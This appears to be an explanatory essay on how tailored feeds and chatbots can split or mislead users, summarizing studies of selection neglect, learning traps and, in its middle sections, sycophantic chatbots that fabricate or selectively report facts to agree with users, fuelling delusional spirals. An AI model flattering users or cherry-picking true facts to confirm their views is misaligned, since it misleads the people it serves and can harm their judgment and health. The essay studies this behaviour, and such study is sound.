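It is harder to infer what a real feed has left out, because the feed has no visible gaps. When a friend who usually posts about vaccines goes quiet after a study comes out, the user may notice, but a feed that omits the study just shows another video. There is also usually far more evidence than a feed can show, so it can fill every slot with items that suit the user.

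*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a sender who wants to influence a receiver chooses which verifiable evidence to disclose from a larger pool. The design separates the effect of selecting evidence from the effect of concealing it, and the results confirmed the theory's main qualitative predictions.

Suppose a feed can choose from ten items, each right 60% of the time, and it shows an undecided user three that support a claim. A naive user, who ignores the selection, raises her credence from 0.5 to 0.77. An informed user knows that the feed shows three supporting items whenever it can find them. It could find them 99% of the time if the claim were true and 83% of the time if it were false, so her credence rises only to 0.54. With a hundred items to choose from, the feed could practically always find three whether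 or not the claim were true, and she would learn almost nothing.

Such a feed doesn't drive informed users apart, but it may not bring them together either. If one starts at 0.3 and another at 0.7, they will stay close to those credences unless they get evidence elsewhere. The split is transient because the feed will eventually fail to find three suitable items, but with a hundred to choose from, that could take longer than a human lifetime.

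### Do people allow for evidence they don't see?

In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) tested this in a setting much like a tailored feed. Participants had to estimate the average of six numbers that a computer drew at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They first saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them the other numbers on the side they had guessed, adding some from the opposite side only if there were fewer than three. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before starting.

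In one task, participants typically saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, while two other numbers stayed hidden. The hidden numbers had to be below 100, so the best guess for each was 70, and the best estimate of the average of all six was 110. Someone who ignored the hidden numbers would answer 130. The average answer was 119, compared with 110 in a control group that saw a 70 in place of each hidden number.

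Enke measures neglect on a scale where 0 is the correct Bayesian answer and 1 is the average of only the visible numbers. Across all eight tasks, the selection raised neglect by 0.4 to 0.6 on average. But participants fell largely into two groups, as 87% of those who answered consistently either corrected fully for the hidden numbers or ignored them completely.

Most participants who ignored the hidden numbers had the ability to correct for them. Almost 80% of participants gave the right answer when Enke asked what the average of several numbers above or below 100 would be. Many made the same mistake when the computer hid numbers at random, which suggests they weren't thinking about hidden numbers at all. Neglect was greater when the arithmetic was harder. A hint to pay attention to the hidden numbers cut neglect roughly in half, but feedback on six earlier tasks didn't reduce it.

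These results fit Bowen and colleagues' model only loosely. All the model's agents make the same small mistake, but in three versions of Enke's experiment, just under a quarter of participants were best described as ignoring the hidden numbers entirely or almost entirely. The thresholds in the second column of the table apply to people like them, and evidence that is right 55% or even 70% of the time may not be enough for them to learn the truth. People who allow for selection would learn it from the same friends or feed, so a split could also develop between these two groups.

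Each task in Enke's experiment was a separate puzzle, and a session took about fifty minutes. The experiment therefore can't show whether someone who looked into the same question for years would eventually wonder what evidence was missing.

Later experiments have found similar mistakes in other settings. In *Everyday Econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024) found strong evidence of selection neglect when people made investment decisions after seeing how other people's investments had turned out. The neglect did more harm when the other investors were more sophisticated, possibly because skilled investors avoid bad projects, so the visible results look better than those of a typical project.

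Experiments on disclosure have found similar results. Bowen and colleagues cite one by Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in which receivers weren't sceptical enough when a sender disclosed nothing, even after many rounds of playing the sender themselves. In *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders could disclose either one or two attributes. When there were two, senders expected receivers to be more suspicious of omissions, so they disclosed more unfavourable information, but receivers didn't become more suspicious.

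People may even give extra weight to evidence they want to read. In *Self-selection of Information and Belief Update* (2025), participants said which reports on COVID-19 vaccines they wanted to read, and the researchers randomly gave them either a report they had chosen or one they hadn't. People who thought a vaccine was more effective were more likely to choose to read about it, and participants changed their beliefs more in response to reports they had chosen. A feed that predicts what users would choose may therefore influence them more than a random selection would.

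### What users know about their feeds

Enke's participants knew the exact selection rule, unlike users of commercial feeds. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) cites a study by Eslami and colleagues in which more than half of 40 Facebook users didn't know that an algorithm selected their News Feed. It also cites a survey in which 44% of YouTube users didn't know that the "Not interested" button was meant to influence their recommendations.

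The Facebook finding is about a decade old, as *Bonsai* (2025) points out, and awareness has probably grown since then. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) believed that algorithms rely mainly on engagement and saw a feed designed to maximize it as biased and one-sided. However, some of the users most satisfied with their own feeds credited themselves, including one who said, "I and I alone curate my own feed and content."

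Even users who recognize the bias know only its direction. Users in the example with the 90% filter knew the direction too, but they still ended up split because they underestimated how much the feed hid. Platforms could tell users more, but *The Ranking Effect* reports that early research on explanations of Facebook's feed found limited benefits, partly because the explanations were too generic.

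Users might instead learn an unfamiliar source's bias from experience, by comparing the source with ones they already know. *Learning News Bias* (Hu, Kovach and Li, 2023) shows that this works for a rational user as long as she is right about the familiar sources. In its model, each report equals the truth plus the source's bias and some random error, and a user who starts with an open mind about the biases eventually learns them all.

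The method fails if she is certain of something false about a familiar source. Suppose a voter is certain that her usual channel is one unit less conservative than it really is, and the channel's random errors vary as much as the truth itself does. In the long run, she will judge every unfamiliar source to be half a unit more liberal than it is, and her own conclusions will be half a unit too conservative. A voter with the opposite false belief will err by the same amount in the other direction, so the two will draw different conclusions from the same reports no matter how long they follow them.

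## Can a chatbot that agrees with its users split a population of rational ones?

It can, if users treat its replies as a fair sample of the evidence and it is sycophantic often enough. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, by Kartik Chandra and three colleagues, shows how this happens with a simulated user who applies Bayes' rule correctly, has no special preference for agreement, and starts out undecided.

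Chandra and colleagues wanted to explain "delusional spiraling", in which people become dangerously confident in outlandish beliefs during long conversations with a chatbot. For example, Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 such cases.

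### How a round of conversation works

The user is unsure about a claim, such as that vaccines are safe. In the simulations the claim is true. Each round has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, chosen at random according to her credence. If her credence that vaccines are safe is 0.7, she says so in 70% of rounds and says the opposite in the other 30%.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts that bear on the claim. Each fact supports the claim with probability 3/5 if the claim is true and 2/5 if it is false.
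3. The chatbot reports one fact to the user.
4. The user updates her credence by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

In the third step, the chatbot gives whichever reply will most increase the user's credence in the opinion she has just voiced, with probability π, the *sycophancy rate*. Otherwise it is impartial, picking one of the two facts at random and reporting it accurately.

Chandra and colleagues compare two kinds of sycophantic chatbot. A fabricating chatbot can misreport a fact, such as by saying a study linked vaccines to autism when it found no link. A truthful chatbot can only choose which of the facts it drew to report, so it might leave out the study and mention a child's severe allergic reaction instead. Neither consistently favors one side, and if the user changes her mind, the sycophantic replies switch to supporting her new view.

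A naive user assumes that every reply is impartial, so each one multiplies or divides her odds on the falsehood by 1.5. She goes from undecided to 99% confidence in the falsehood once misleading replies outnumber the others by 12, which Chandra and colleagues call a "catastrophic" spiral. For each sycophancy rate from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, they ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds and counted how many users ever reached 99% confidence.

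### What the simulations found

| | Naive user | Informed user |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricating chatbot | Spirals become more common as π rises, and reach 50% of conversations at π = 1 | Far fewer spirals, but more than with an impartial chatbot when π is between 0.1 and 0.5 |
| Truthful chatbot | Fewer spirals than with fabrication, but they still become more common as π rises | Far fewer spirals, but more than with an impartial chatbot when π is 0.2 or higher |

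With an impartial chatbot, bad luck alone can produce a spiral, but the chance of ever getting 12 replies behind is (2/3)¹², or less than 1%. For naive users, a sycophancy rate (π) of 0.1 was enough to raise the number of spirals significantly, whichever kind of chatbot they used. When π is 1, the fabricating chatbot's replies contain no information about the world. Users are then equally likely to become certain of either side, and which side they end up on depends mostly on the opinion they happen to voice first.

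To check that sycophancy had an effect beyond that of falsehood alone, Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that fabricated replies at random. Naive users sometimes spiralled with this chatbot too, but less often than with the sycophantic one at every rate above zero. A random fabrication can push a user toward the falsehood, but it doesn't make the next fabrication more likely to push her the same way. With a sycophantic chatbot, each misleading reply makes her more likely to voice the false opinion again, and so to get another misleading reply.

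#### Why true facts are enough

Only 40% of the truthful chatbot's facts point to the falsehood. But if the user voices the false opinion, 64% of its sycophantic replies do, because at least one of its two facts is misleading 64% of the time. If she voices the true opinion instead, 84% of its sycophantic replies point to the truth. Two naive users can therefore get opposite impressions from the same pool of accurate facts.

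This weakens the case for a common remedy, making chatbots retrieve documents and cite their sources. Chandra and colleagues intend the truthful chatbot as a model of such a system. Retrieval reduces fabrication, but a user who checks every citation and finds it accurate still can't see the facts the chatbot left out.

### Which of these errors would last?

The simulations don't distinguish lasting errors from temporary ones. A user counts as deluded if she reaches 99% confidence in the falsehood once, even if later replies lower her confidence. The count may also miss users who are drifting toward the falsehood too slowly to reach that level within 100 rounds.

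A better test of stability is what happens to a naive user who is already sure of the falsehood. She voices it in almost every round. If the replies still move her toward the truth on average, she will eventually recover. The paper doesn't calculate whether they do, but its parameters are enough to work it out.

With the fabricating chatbot, a sycophantic reply always moves her one step away from the truth. An impartial reply moves her toward the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5, for an average gain of 1/5 of a step. Her average movement toward the truth in each round is therefore:

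**(1 − π)/5 − π**

This is negative when π is greater than **1/6**, or about 17%.

With the truthful chatbot, a sycophantic reply moves her toward the truth only when both facts support it, which happens 9 times in 25. The other 16 times it moves her away, for an average loss of 7/25 of a step. Her average movement is:

**(1 − π)/5 − 7π/25**

This is negative when π is greater than **5/12**, or about 42%.

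Below the threshold, all naive users eventually learn the truth, so any split between them is temporary. Above it, some become permanently sure of the falsehood and the rest of the truth, so the polarization is stable. The extra spirals that Chandra and colleagues found at a sycophancy rate of 0.1 are therefore temporary with either chatbot.

The same parameters determine how many users who start undecided end up permanently wrong. These figures are also calculations, not results from the paper:

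| Sycophancy rate π | Permanently wrong, fabricating chatbot | Permanently wrong, truthful chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 5% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 3% |
| 0.7 | 40% | 9% |
| 1 | 50% | 15% |

Temporary errors can still last a long time. At a sycophancy rate of 0.16, just under the fabricating chatbot's threshold, a user who is sure of the falsehood moves less than one step toward the truth per hundred rounds.

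Real chatbots may well be above the thresholds. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that puts the sycophancy rate of leading models at 50% to 70%, although a sycophantic answer in a test isn't necessarily the most validating reply possible.

#### How much depends on the parameters

The fabricating chatbot's threshold is the same as the one for a feed that replaces contrary items with supportive ones, and it depends only on the quality of the evidence. The truthful chatbot's threshold also depends on how many facts it can choose from. Chandra and colleagues set this number at two for convenience, but a real chatbot usually has many more:

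| Facts to choose from | Sycophancy rate above which a naive user can stay wrong |
|---|---|
| 2 | 42% |
| 3 | 26% |
| 4 | 21% |
| 10 | 17% |

With ten facts, there is a 99% chance that at least one is misleading, so the truthful chatbot is nearly as dangerous as the fabricating one. The difference between the two columns of the previous table is therefore probably too large for topics with many relevant facts.

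If the evidence were clearer, with each fact pointing to the truth 90% of the time, two facts would both do so 81% of the time. A truthful chatbot choosing between them would then move even a committed doubter toward the truth on average, however sycophantic it was. A chatbot that fabricated facts could still keep her wrong if its sycophancy rate were above 44%.

#### A model in which flattery has to continue

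Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, find a threshold in a different kind of model. The user's log-odds, H, change smoothly under two influences. The user's own habits of thought pull H back to where it would rest without a chatbot, and the chatbot's agreement pushes it further out. For a user who would otherwise be undecided, the rate of change is:

**aH − 2r sinh(H)**

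The strength of the feedback, a, is the product of how much the chatbot echoes the user and how much the user likes flattery. The parameter r measures how readily the user switches between the two views without a chatbot. The hyperbolic sine, sinh(H), grows much faster than H when H is large, so the pull back to the middle always exceeds the feedback once H is large enough.

If a is less than 2r, the user returns to being undecided. If a is greater than 2r, even a slight leaning grows until the user settles on one side. With r = 0.5 and a = 2, for example, the two resting points are at credences of about 0.1 and 0.9. Strong enough outside evidence can remove the resting point on the false side.

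The user in Ghosh and colleagues' model is not a Bayesian, so when the flattery stops, the user drifts back to the middle without learning anything new. Chandra and colleagues' naive user would stay where she was until she saw new evidence, because she thinks she has already seen a lot. If she was 12 replies behind, impartial replies would take about 60 rounds on average to bring her back to 0.5.

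### What does knowing about the sycophancy change?

The informed user in Chandra and colleagues' simulations knows how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies, but not how often it is sycophantic. She first considers every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely, then updates her beliefs about both the claim and the rate after each reply.

On average, these users learned roughly how sycophantic their chatbot was. When the rate of sycophancy was high, they discounted the replies and their beliefs stayed near 0.5. When it was low, they trusted the replies more and moved toward the truth. With the fabricating chatbot, spirals became less common once π reached 0.6, because a chatbot that nearly always agrees is easy to recognize. The truthful chatbot caused more spirals among informed users than the fabricating one did. Chandra and colleagues suspect this is because selection among true facts is harder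 to detect.

Chandra and colleagues compare the remaining risk to *Bayesian persuasion*, a result by the economists Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011). Suppose 30% of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. A prosecutor designs an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. These two groups each make up 30% of all defendants, so an incriminated defendant is 50% likely to be guilty. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows how the investigation works and that only 30% are guilty.

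The prosecutor arranges the evidence so that the judge's estimate of guilt reaches the threshold for conviction more often, although her average estimate is still 30%. In the same way, a sycophantic chatbot can make an informed user reach 99% confidence in a falsehood more often than an impartial chatbot would.

Bayes' rule limits how often this can happen, whatever the chatbot does. If an informed user starts undecided and her assumptions about the chatbot are correct, her chance of ever reaching 99% confidence in the falsehood is at most 1 in 99, averaged over the sycophancy rates she considered possible. The simulations are consistent with this limit. According to PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, the axis on the chart for informed users goes up to only 1.5%, compared with 60% for naive users. So sycophancy could mislead a few of these informed users, but it couldn't split them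 into two large camps.

#### How an informed user eventually finds out

An informed user's remaining error is also temporary in this model, because she can compare the replies she gets after voicing each opinion. If the truthful chatbot is sycophantic half the time, its replies support the claim this often:

| | If the claim is true | If the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| After she affirms the claim | 72% | 52% |
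| After she denies it | 48% | 28% |
| Average of the two | 60% | 40% |

The sycophancy adds as much to the first row as it takes from the second, so it cancels out in the average at every sycophancy rate. With enough rounds, she can therefore tell whether the claim is true even if the truthful chatbot is always sycophantic. The comparison also works with the fabricating chatbot, unless it fabricates every reply. The paper doesn't report this long-run result, which is also calculated from its assumptions.

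She does have to keep voicing both opinions. Suppose she only expresses doubt to a fabricating chatbot, and 30% of its replies support the claim. The claim could be true and the chatbot sycophantic half the time, or false and the chatbot sycophantic a quarter of the time. She can't tell which from the replies alone. Ghosh and colleagues suggest a similar check, in which an undecided user starts several conversations, leans slightly one way or the other in each, and sees whether the chatbot's evidence conflicts.

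Real people may not use what they know in this way. Torres and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery, both eventually suspected that their chatbots were being sycophantic, but they kept spiralling. Chandra and colleagues cite studies in which some people who noticed sycophancy became more sceptical, while others accepted it or even liked it.

#### Users who start on opposite sides

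Informed users who begin with opposite views can end up closer together after talking to a sycophantic chatbot. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) models a chatbot that has a noisy but honest estimate of the right answer. The chatbot shifts this estimate toward the side each user favours, and each user subtracts the shift she expects.

Suppose one user would answer 40 and another 60, and each gives equal weight to her own view and the chatbot's advice. The chatbot's estimate is 55. With a shift of 10, it tells the first user 45 and the second 65. The result depends on what they expect:

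| Shift by the chatbot | Shift users expect | Final answers | Gap (initially 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 47.5 and 57.5 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | 42.5 and 62.5 | 20 |
| 20 | 0 | 37.5 and 67.5 | 30 |

Users who expect the chatbot's full shift toward their side can undo it, and the advice then brings their beliefs closer together because both are learning from the same estimate. The gap between their beliefs grows only if the unexpected part of the shift is more than half the initial gap.

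Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment with 1,500 participants fits this account. Compared with no chatbot, a sycophantic chatbot brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together.

The model covers only one piece of advice. If the advice kept coming, users who expected no shift would gradually give up their starting views, but the unnoticed shift would remain. With a shift of 10, one user would settle 10 below the right answer and the other 10 above it. Their disagreement would last, but its size would be fixed and neither user would be completely wrong.

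### When average belief stays put but individuals become certain

Batista and Griffiths analyse a chatbot that generates evidence as if the user's hypothesis were true each time the user states one. Its replies contain no information about the world, but the user treats the evidence as a sample from the real world.

As in Chandra and colleagues' model, the user states each hypothesis with a probability equal to her credence in it. Suppose that her credence in a claim is 0.3 and that evidence supports it 60% of the time if it is true and 40% of the time if it is false. She states the claim 30% of the time and denies it 70% of the time, so the chatbot's evidence supports the claim with probability 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4, or 46%.

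If the evidence supports the claim, her credence rises to 0.39. Otherwise it falls to 0.22. The average, weighted by how often each happens, is 0.46 × 0.39 + 0.54 × 0.22, which is 0.30 again.

Batista and Griffiths prove that this holds for any set of hypotheses. A Bayesian predicts the evidence by weighting each hypothesis by her credence in it. The chatbot generates evidence from a hypothesis drawn with those same weights, so the evidence has exactly the frequencies she predicted. Evidence that arrives as often as she expects doesn't change her credence on average. The same is true in every later round, so a population of such users never gets closer to the truth.

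Each individual, however, eventually becomes nearly sure that the claim is true or nearly sure that it is false. If her credence rises to 0.39, for example, she states the claim more often and gets more evidence for it.

These two results determine how large the camps will be. If everyone starts with a credence of 0.3, the average credence is still 0.3 at the end. By then almost everyone is near 0 or near 1, so about 30% of people must be near 1. If 1,000 people with this prior each used such a chatbot for long enough, about 300 would become sure that the claim was true and 700 that it was false. The numbers would be the same whether or not the claim was true.

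This is a case of a theorem Joseph Doob proved in 1949. *Martingale posterior distributions* (Fong, Holmes and Walker, 2021) explains that if you repeatedly draw a new observation from your own current predictions and update on it, your final estimate has the same distribution as your initial beliefs.

In one example, Fong and colleagues estimate an unknown average from ten real observations. They then generate 1,000 more from the model's own predictions, and repeat this many times. Each run settles on a different value, and the spread of these values almost matches the uncertainty left after the ten real observations. The generated data make each run look precise, but they add no information. Fong and colleagues do this knowingly, as a statistical method, while the user in Batista and Griffiths's model doesn't know that her evidence comes from her own beliefs.

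The 30% figure depends on how the chatbot agrees. When π is 1, Chandra and colleagues' fabricating chatbot supports whatever the user says every time, rather than 60% of the time. A user whose credence in a claim is 0.31 would then have only about a 10% chance of becoming sure of it. She denies the claim more often than she affirms it, so constant support for whatever she says strengthens her disbelief more quickly. In both models, users rarely become sure of a claim they first thought unlikely, but a small proportion of users can still be many people. If a billion people gave an outlandish claim a credence of 0.001, about a million of them would become sure of it under Batista and Griffiths's model.

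#### What happened to people's confidence

In their 2-4-6 experiment, Batista and Griffiths also measured confidence. With each guess, participants rated how likely it was to be right, from 0 to 100. The table sets the change in these ratings beside the discovery rates for four of the five conditions:

| Examples from the chatbot | Found the rule | Average change in confidence from first to third guess |
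|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Default chatbot | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Chosen to confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |

In the fifth condition, the chatbot praised participants' thinking but had no instructions about which examples to give, and 11.8% found the rule. Discovery rates differed fairly little among the conditions other than random examples, and the difference between confirming and contradicting examples could be due to chance.

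The confidence results fit the theory better. Among people who didn't find the rule, those who got confirming examples became 10.5 points more confident, while those who got contradicting examples became 15.8 points less confident. The default chatbot raised confidence about as much as one instructed to confirm.

Most people who saw random examples seem to have learned only that they were wrong. More than 70% of this group still didn't find the rule, and the group's confidence fell by over half the scale. The size of this fall is somewhat uncertain because 16% of the group gave no final rating, compared with 2% of those who saw confirming examples.

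The experiment doesn't test the prediction about a split, because everyone started from the same three numbers, and people who share a starting point may well make the same mistake. A better test would begin with people whose initial probability for a claim is known, let them talk to the chatbot for much longer, and check whether the proportion who became sure the claim was true matched that probability.

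### When the chatbot also learns from its users

In the models so far, each user's conversation is separate. But companies train new versions of their chatbots on what users write and prefer, so one person's beliefs can affect what the chatbots tell others. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that this feedback could make a whole population confident in the same false belief.

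In the model, users try to estimate a quantity. Each user keeps taking noisy but unbiased measurements and also hears the chatbot's estimate. In the main version of the argument, the chatbot takes no measurements, or none that matter much, and bases its estimate largely on what users believe. Users treat the chatbot as an independent source, so they count their own earlier beliefs again each time it repeats them.

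Let λ₁ be how much weight the chatbot gives each user's belief, let λ₂ be how much weight each user gives the chatbot's, and let n be the number of users. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. Everyone settles on a false value when:

**n × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1**

The left side is the factor by which old estimates gain weight each time they go from the users to the chatbot and back. If it is greater than 1, the first few measurements gain weight so quickly that new ones can't outweigh them. Because these early measurements are always at least slightly off, the group becomes ever more confident of a wrong value. If the factor is 1 or less, everyone learns the truth. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough for lock-in, although Qiu and colleagues note that people may give each opinion less weight as a group grows.

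The hypothesis predicts a shared error rather than a split, because everyone uses the same chatbot. Qiu and colleagues illustrated this with a simulation in which 100 language-model agents discussed four questions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView with a central "authority" that summarized the agents' own beliefs. On whether people will remember the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg as a failure for not retiring, the agents started in two camps, but after 200 rounds nearly all of them were at one end of the scale. The same happened on the other three questions, so the feedback removed a split in this simulation. However, the agents received no outside evidence, and an authority may sway language models more easily than people.

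The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a collection of conversations between about 167,000 people and ChatGPT models. The variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages fell over time for GPT-4 but rose for GPT-3.5-turbo. Variety tended to fall after switches to newer versions, as the hypothesis predicts. But people can use a narrower range of concepts and still disagree, and other changes at those times could explain the result.

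A chatbot that adapts to each person could turn the shared error into many separate ones. Qiu and colleagues say that personalization would only replace one echo chamber for everybody with a smaller one for each user. Their formula suggests that it would also make lock-in harder. With one user, lock-in requires λ₁ × λ₂ > 1, so it can't happen if the user and the chatbot each give the other less weight than themselves.

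A sycophantic chatbot could still meet this condition. If it gave the user's belief three times the weight of its own information, she would only need to trust it slightly more than a third as much as she trusts herself. Her early measurements would then permanently affect her belief, and another user with different early measurements would become equally sure of a different value.

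## When do the costs of a false belief correct it?

In the filter model, the user saw only the evidence the system let through. Most people also learn from experience. Someone who wrongly believes a shortcut is faster can find out by driving it, whatever her feed shows her. But the consequences of a false belief can correct it only if they give the believer evidence and she interprets it correctly, so even a harmful false belief can persist.

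### How much experience does it take to beat a filter?

Suppose that for every item the system considers showing, the user also gets w pieces of evidence from direct experience, which the system can't hide. Each piece points to the truth with probability q, just as the items do. Experience then moves a user who leans the wrong way toward the truth by w(2q − 1) items on average. The most a filter can do is hide every contrary item, so that she sees only the misleading ones, which come up with probability 1 − q. Her experience outweighs them when:

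**w > (1 − q)/(2q − 1)**

Above this threshold, no filter can sustain the false belief, although a system that replaces contrary items with supportive ones can hold out for longer:

| Signal quality q | w needed if the system hides half of contrary items | w needed if it hides all of them | w needed if it replaces all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1.75 | 4.5 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.75 | 2.5 |
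| 0.9 | 0 | 0.125 | 1.25 |

Someone who cooks every day and reads one article about it a week has a w of about 7, which is enough in nearly every case in the table. But personal experience is often less clear than published evidence. If the items are right 60% of the time and her own results only 55%, she needs about eight results per item to overcome a complete filter, instead of two.

The formula doesn't include the size of the reward. As in O'Connor and Weatherall's simulations, a larger payoff advantage helps correct a false belief only by making each result clearer.

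### Beliefs that prevent their own correction

The protection disappears if the false belief leads someone to avoid the better option. Her w is then zero no matter how much she loses by the mistake, as it is for an agent who uses A in the Bala and Goyal model.

This can happen without any filter. Suppose B succeeds 60% of the time, and someone who learns only from her own trials starts with credence 0.55 that it is the better option. Once her failures outnumber her successes, her credence drops below 0.5 and she gives B up for good. The chance that this eventually happens is two in three. If she starts at 0.8, her failures must outnumber her successes by four before she gives up, and the chance of that is 20%.

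Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the *hot stove effect*. Learners repeat what has worked, so they are biased against options that at first look worse than they are. Overrating an option tends to correct itself, because someone who overrates a useless supplement keeps taking it and keeps getting evidence that it does nothing. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the argument to people who try an option less often when they think it is worse, even if they never avoid it completely. In the filter model, trying B less often lowers w, perhaps below the threshold.

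If this is right, tailored evidence should be better at sustaining unjustified fears than unjustified enthusiasms. If a feed persuades one person to avoid a good drug and another to take a useless one, only the second person gets experience that could correct the mistake.

#### An experiment with cartoon bees

In *The limits of learning*, Rich and Gureckis (2018) define a *learning trap* as a stable false belief that forms despite extensive experience. In *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention, and the Formation of Learning Traps*, Liu, Newell and colleagues (2025) tested how such traps form by asking 456 people to play beekeepers.

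The bees differed in number of legs, number of wings and body pattern. Two of these features mattered, and a bee was dangerous only if it had the dangerous version of both, such as two legs and a dotted body. Players earned one point for harvesting honey from a safe bee, lost three for approaching a dangerous one, and earned nothing for avoiding a bee. Each point was worth a penny. Players made 96 decisions with feedback and then 16 test decisions without it.

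About half the players found out after every decision whether the bee was dangerous, while the rest found out only if they approached it. Players could fall into the trap of avoiding every bee with one of the dangerous features, such as every dotted bee. A player who does this never gets stung, so the rule seems to work perfectly, but it earns only two-thirds of the available points.

Liu and colleagues also varied the order of the first 24 bees. In the misleading order, players met dangerous bees before they had seen one of the kinds of safe bee, so a single feature seemed to predict danger. In the helpful order, they met every kind of safe bee first. These are the shares of players who were in the trap at the test:

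| Order of the first bees | Feedback on every bee | Feedback only on bees approached |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.3% | 21.3% |
| Misleading | 8.0% | 42.7% |
| Helpful | 3.7% | 28.9% |

At least 72% of players in each group with feedback on every bee found the correct rule, compared with 40% to 54% in the groups with feedback only on the bees they approached. The remaining players followed neither rule consistently. The helpful order didn't reduce trapping compared with the random one.

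The misleading order contained the same bees as the helpful one, and nothing in it was false. It doubled the rate of trapping compared with the random order, but only among players who got no feedback on what they avoided. A feed that controlled someone's first impressions of something might therefore have a lasting effect, even if everything she saw later were unfiltered, provided that they put her off trying it herself.

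Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, used a simulation to test whether a shortage of feedback alone caused the trap. A simulated learner that got the same amount of feedback, but on randomly chosen bees, didn't fall into it. The trap arose because the learner's beliefs determined which bees it got feedback on.

In the experiment that accompanied this simulation, human players who could learn only by approaching bees approached more of them at the start, which suggests they saw the value of gathering information. Rich and Gureckis also note that the simple hot stove effect, with a single option that sometimes disappoints, has been surprisingly hard to produce in the laboratory. The bee trap is more robust, perhaps because people prefer simple rules and start to ignore the feature they think doesn't matter.

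#### What gets people out

More experience alone doesn't seem to correct a false belief. In *How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?* (Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis, 2024), 19 trapped players played another 64 rounds by themselves, and none found the correct rule. Another 25 could also see the choices, but not the earnings, of a computer partner that used the correct rule, and about a third of them found it.

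Whether trapped players correct their mistake depends heavily on whose choices they see. In an experiment reported in *Overcoming Learning Traps Through Social Learning*, by Hayes, Young and colleagues, nearly 40% of trapped players found the correct rule after watching someone use it. Of those who watched someone use the same mistaken rule they held, 93.3% kept it. Watching a like-minded player did nothing to correct the mistake, though it may not have entrenched it, since Budiono and colleagues' players stayed trapped with no one to watch. Players who had already found the correct rule kept it even after watching someone use a worse one.

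These sessions lasted less than an hour, and nobody's health or politics was at stake. They do show that a trapped learner can depend on other people for the evidence her own choices don't provide. A system that tailors evidence could show her how the options she avoids turn out for others, but a filter would hide that information.

### Which beliefs get feedback?

Beliefs differ greatly in how much evidence a person gets by acting on them:

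| Belief | Feedback from acting on it | Cost of being wrong | Could experience beat a strong filter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether evening coffee keeps her awake | Frequent and quick, if she sometimes drinks it | Small, but repeated | Usually |
| Whether a vaccine works | One or two outcomes that are hard to interpret | Possibly very large | Rarely |
| Whether unemployment has risen under a president | Almost none | Close to nothing | Almost never |

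A false belief about a vaccine can be very harmful and still get almost no feedback from experience. Suppose an illness strikes 1% of unprotected people each year, and a vaccine, if it works, cuts this to 0.1%. A vaccinated person's probability of staying healthy for a year is 0.999 if the vaccine works and 0.99 if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is about 1.009, so it would take about 45 healthy years to provide as much evidence as one item from a feed whose items are right 60% of the time. An unvaccinated person's own health provides no evidence about whether the vaccine works.

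Researchers solve this problem by pooling results from thousands of people. Anyone who wants to know whether the vaccine works therefore has to rely on evidence from others, which a feed can filter and a mistrustful person can ignore.

A doctor sees many more outcomes than a patient, but this doesn't necessarily settle a dispute like the one over Lyme disease. A doctor who never prescribes long courses of antibiotics doesn't see how patients do on them, while one who prescribes them to everyone sees some patients recover but can't tell whether they would have recovered without the drugs.

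Many false political beliefs do practically no harm to the people who hold them. One vote almost never decides an election, so a voter who is wrong about unemployment loses practically nothing by her mistake. She may know a few people who have lost their jobs, but she learns about the national rate from the news. A political belief can harm people when it affects their own choices, such as whether to refuse a vaccine, but they get only weak feedback, as with other medical decisions.

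### Do partisans believe their own answers?

If a false answer to a political question has no consequences for them, people may also give one they don't believe, and a survey would then show a split in belief that doesn't exist. Researchers have tested this by paying people for correct answers.

In *You Cannot be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) asked representative samples of Americans in 2004 and 2008 about economic facts such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt. Among people who identified with a party, 39.6% of answers were wrong in the direction that suited their party and 28.1% were wrong in the other direction, a bias of 11.5 percentage points. When the researchers offered one or two dollars for each correct answer, the bias fell to 6.1 points.

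In the 2008 survey, telling people that accurate answers were important reduced the bias from 9.9 points to 3.4, about as much as paying them, which reduced it to 3.8. This suggests that many partisans' biased answers didn't reflect firm beliefs. Some may have known their answers were wrong, and others may have guessed in their party's favour because they had no reason to think harder. Incentives reduced bias most among people who knew a lot about politics, and made no difference among those who knew little.

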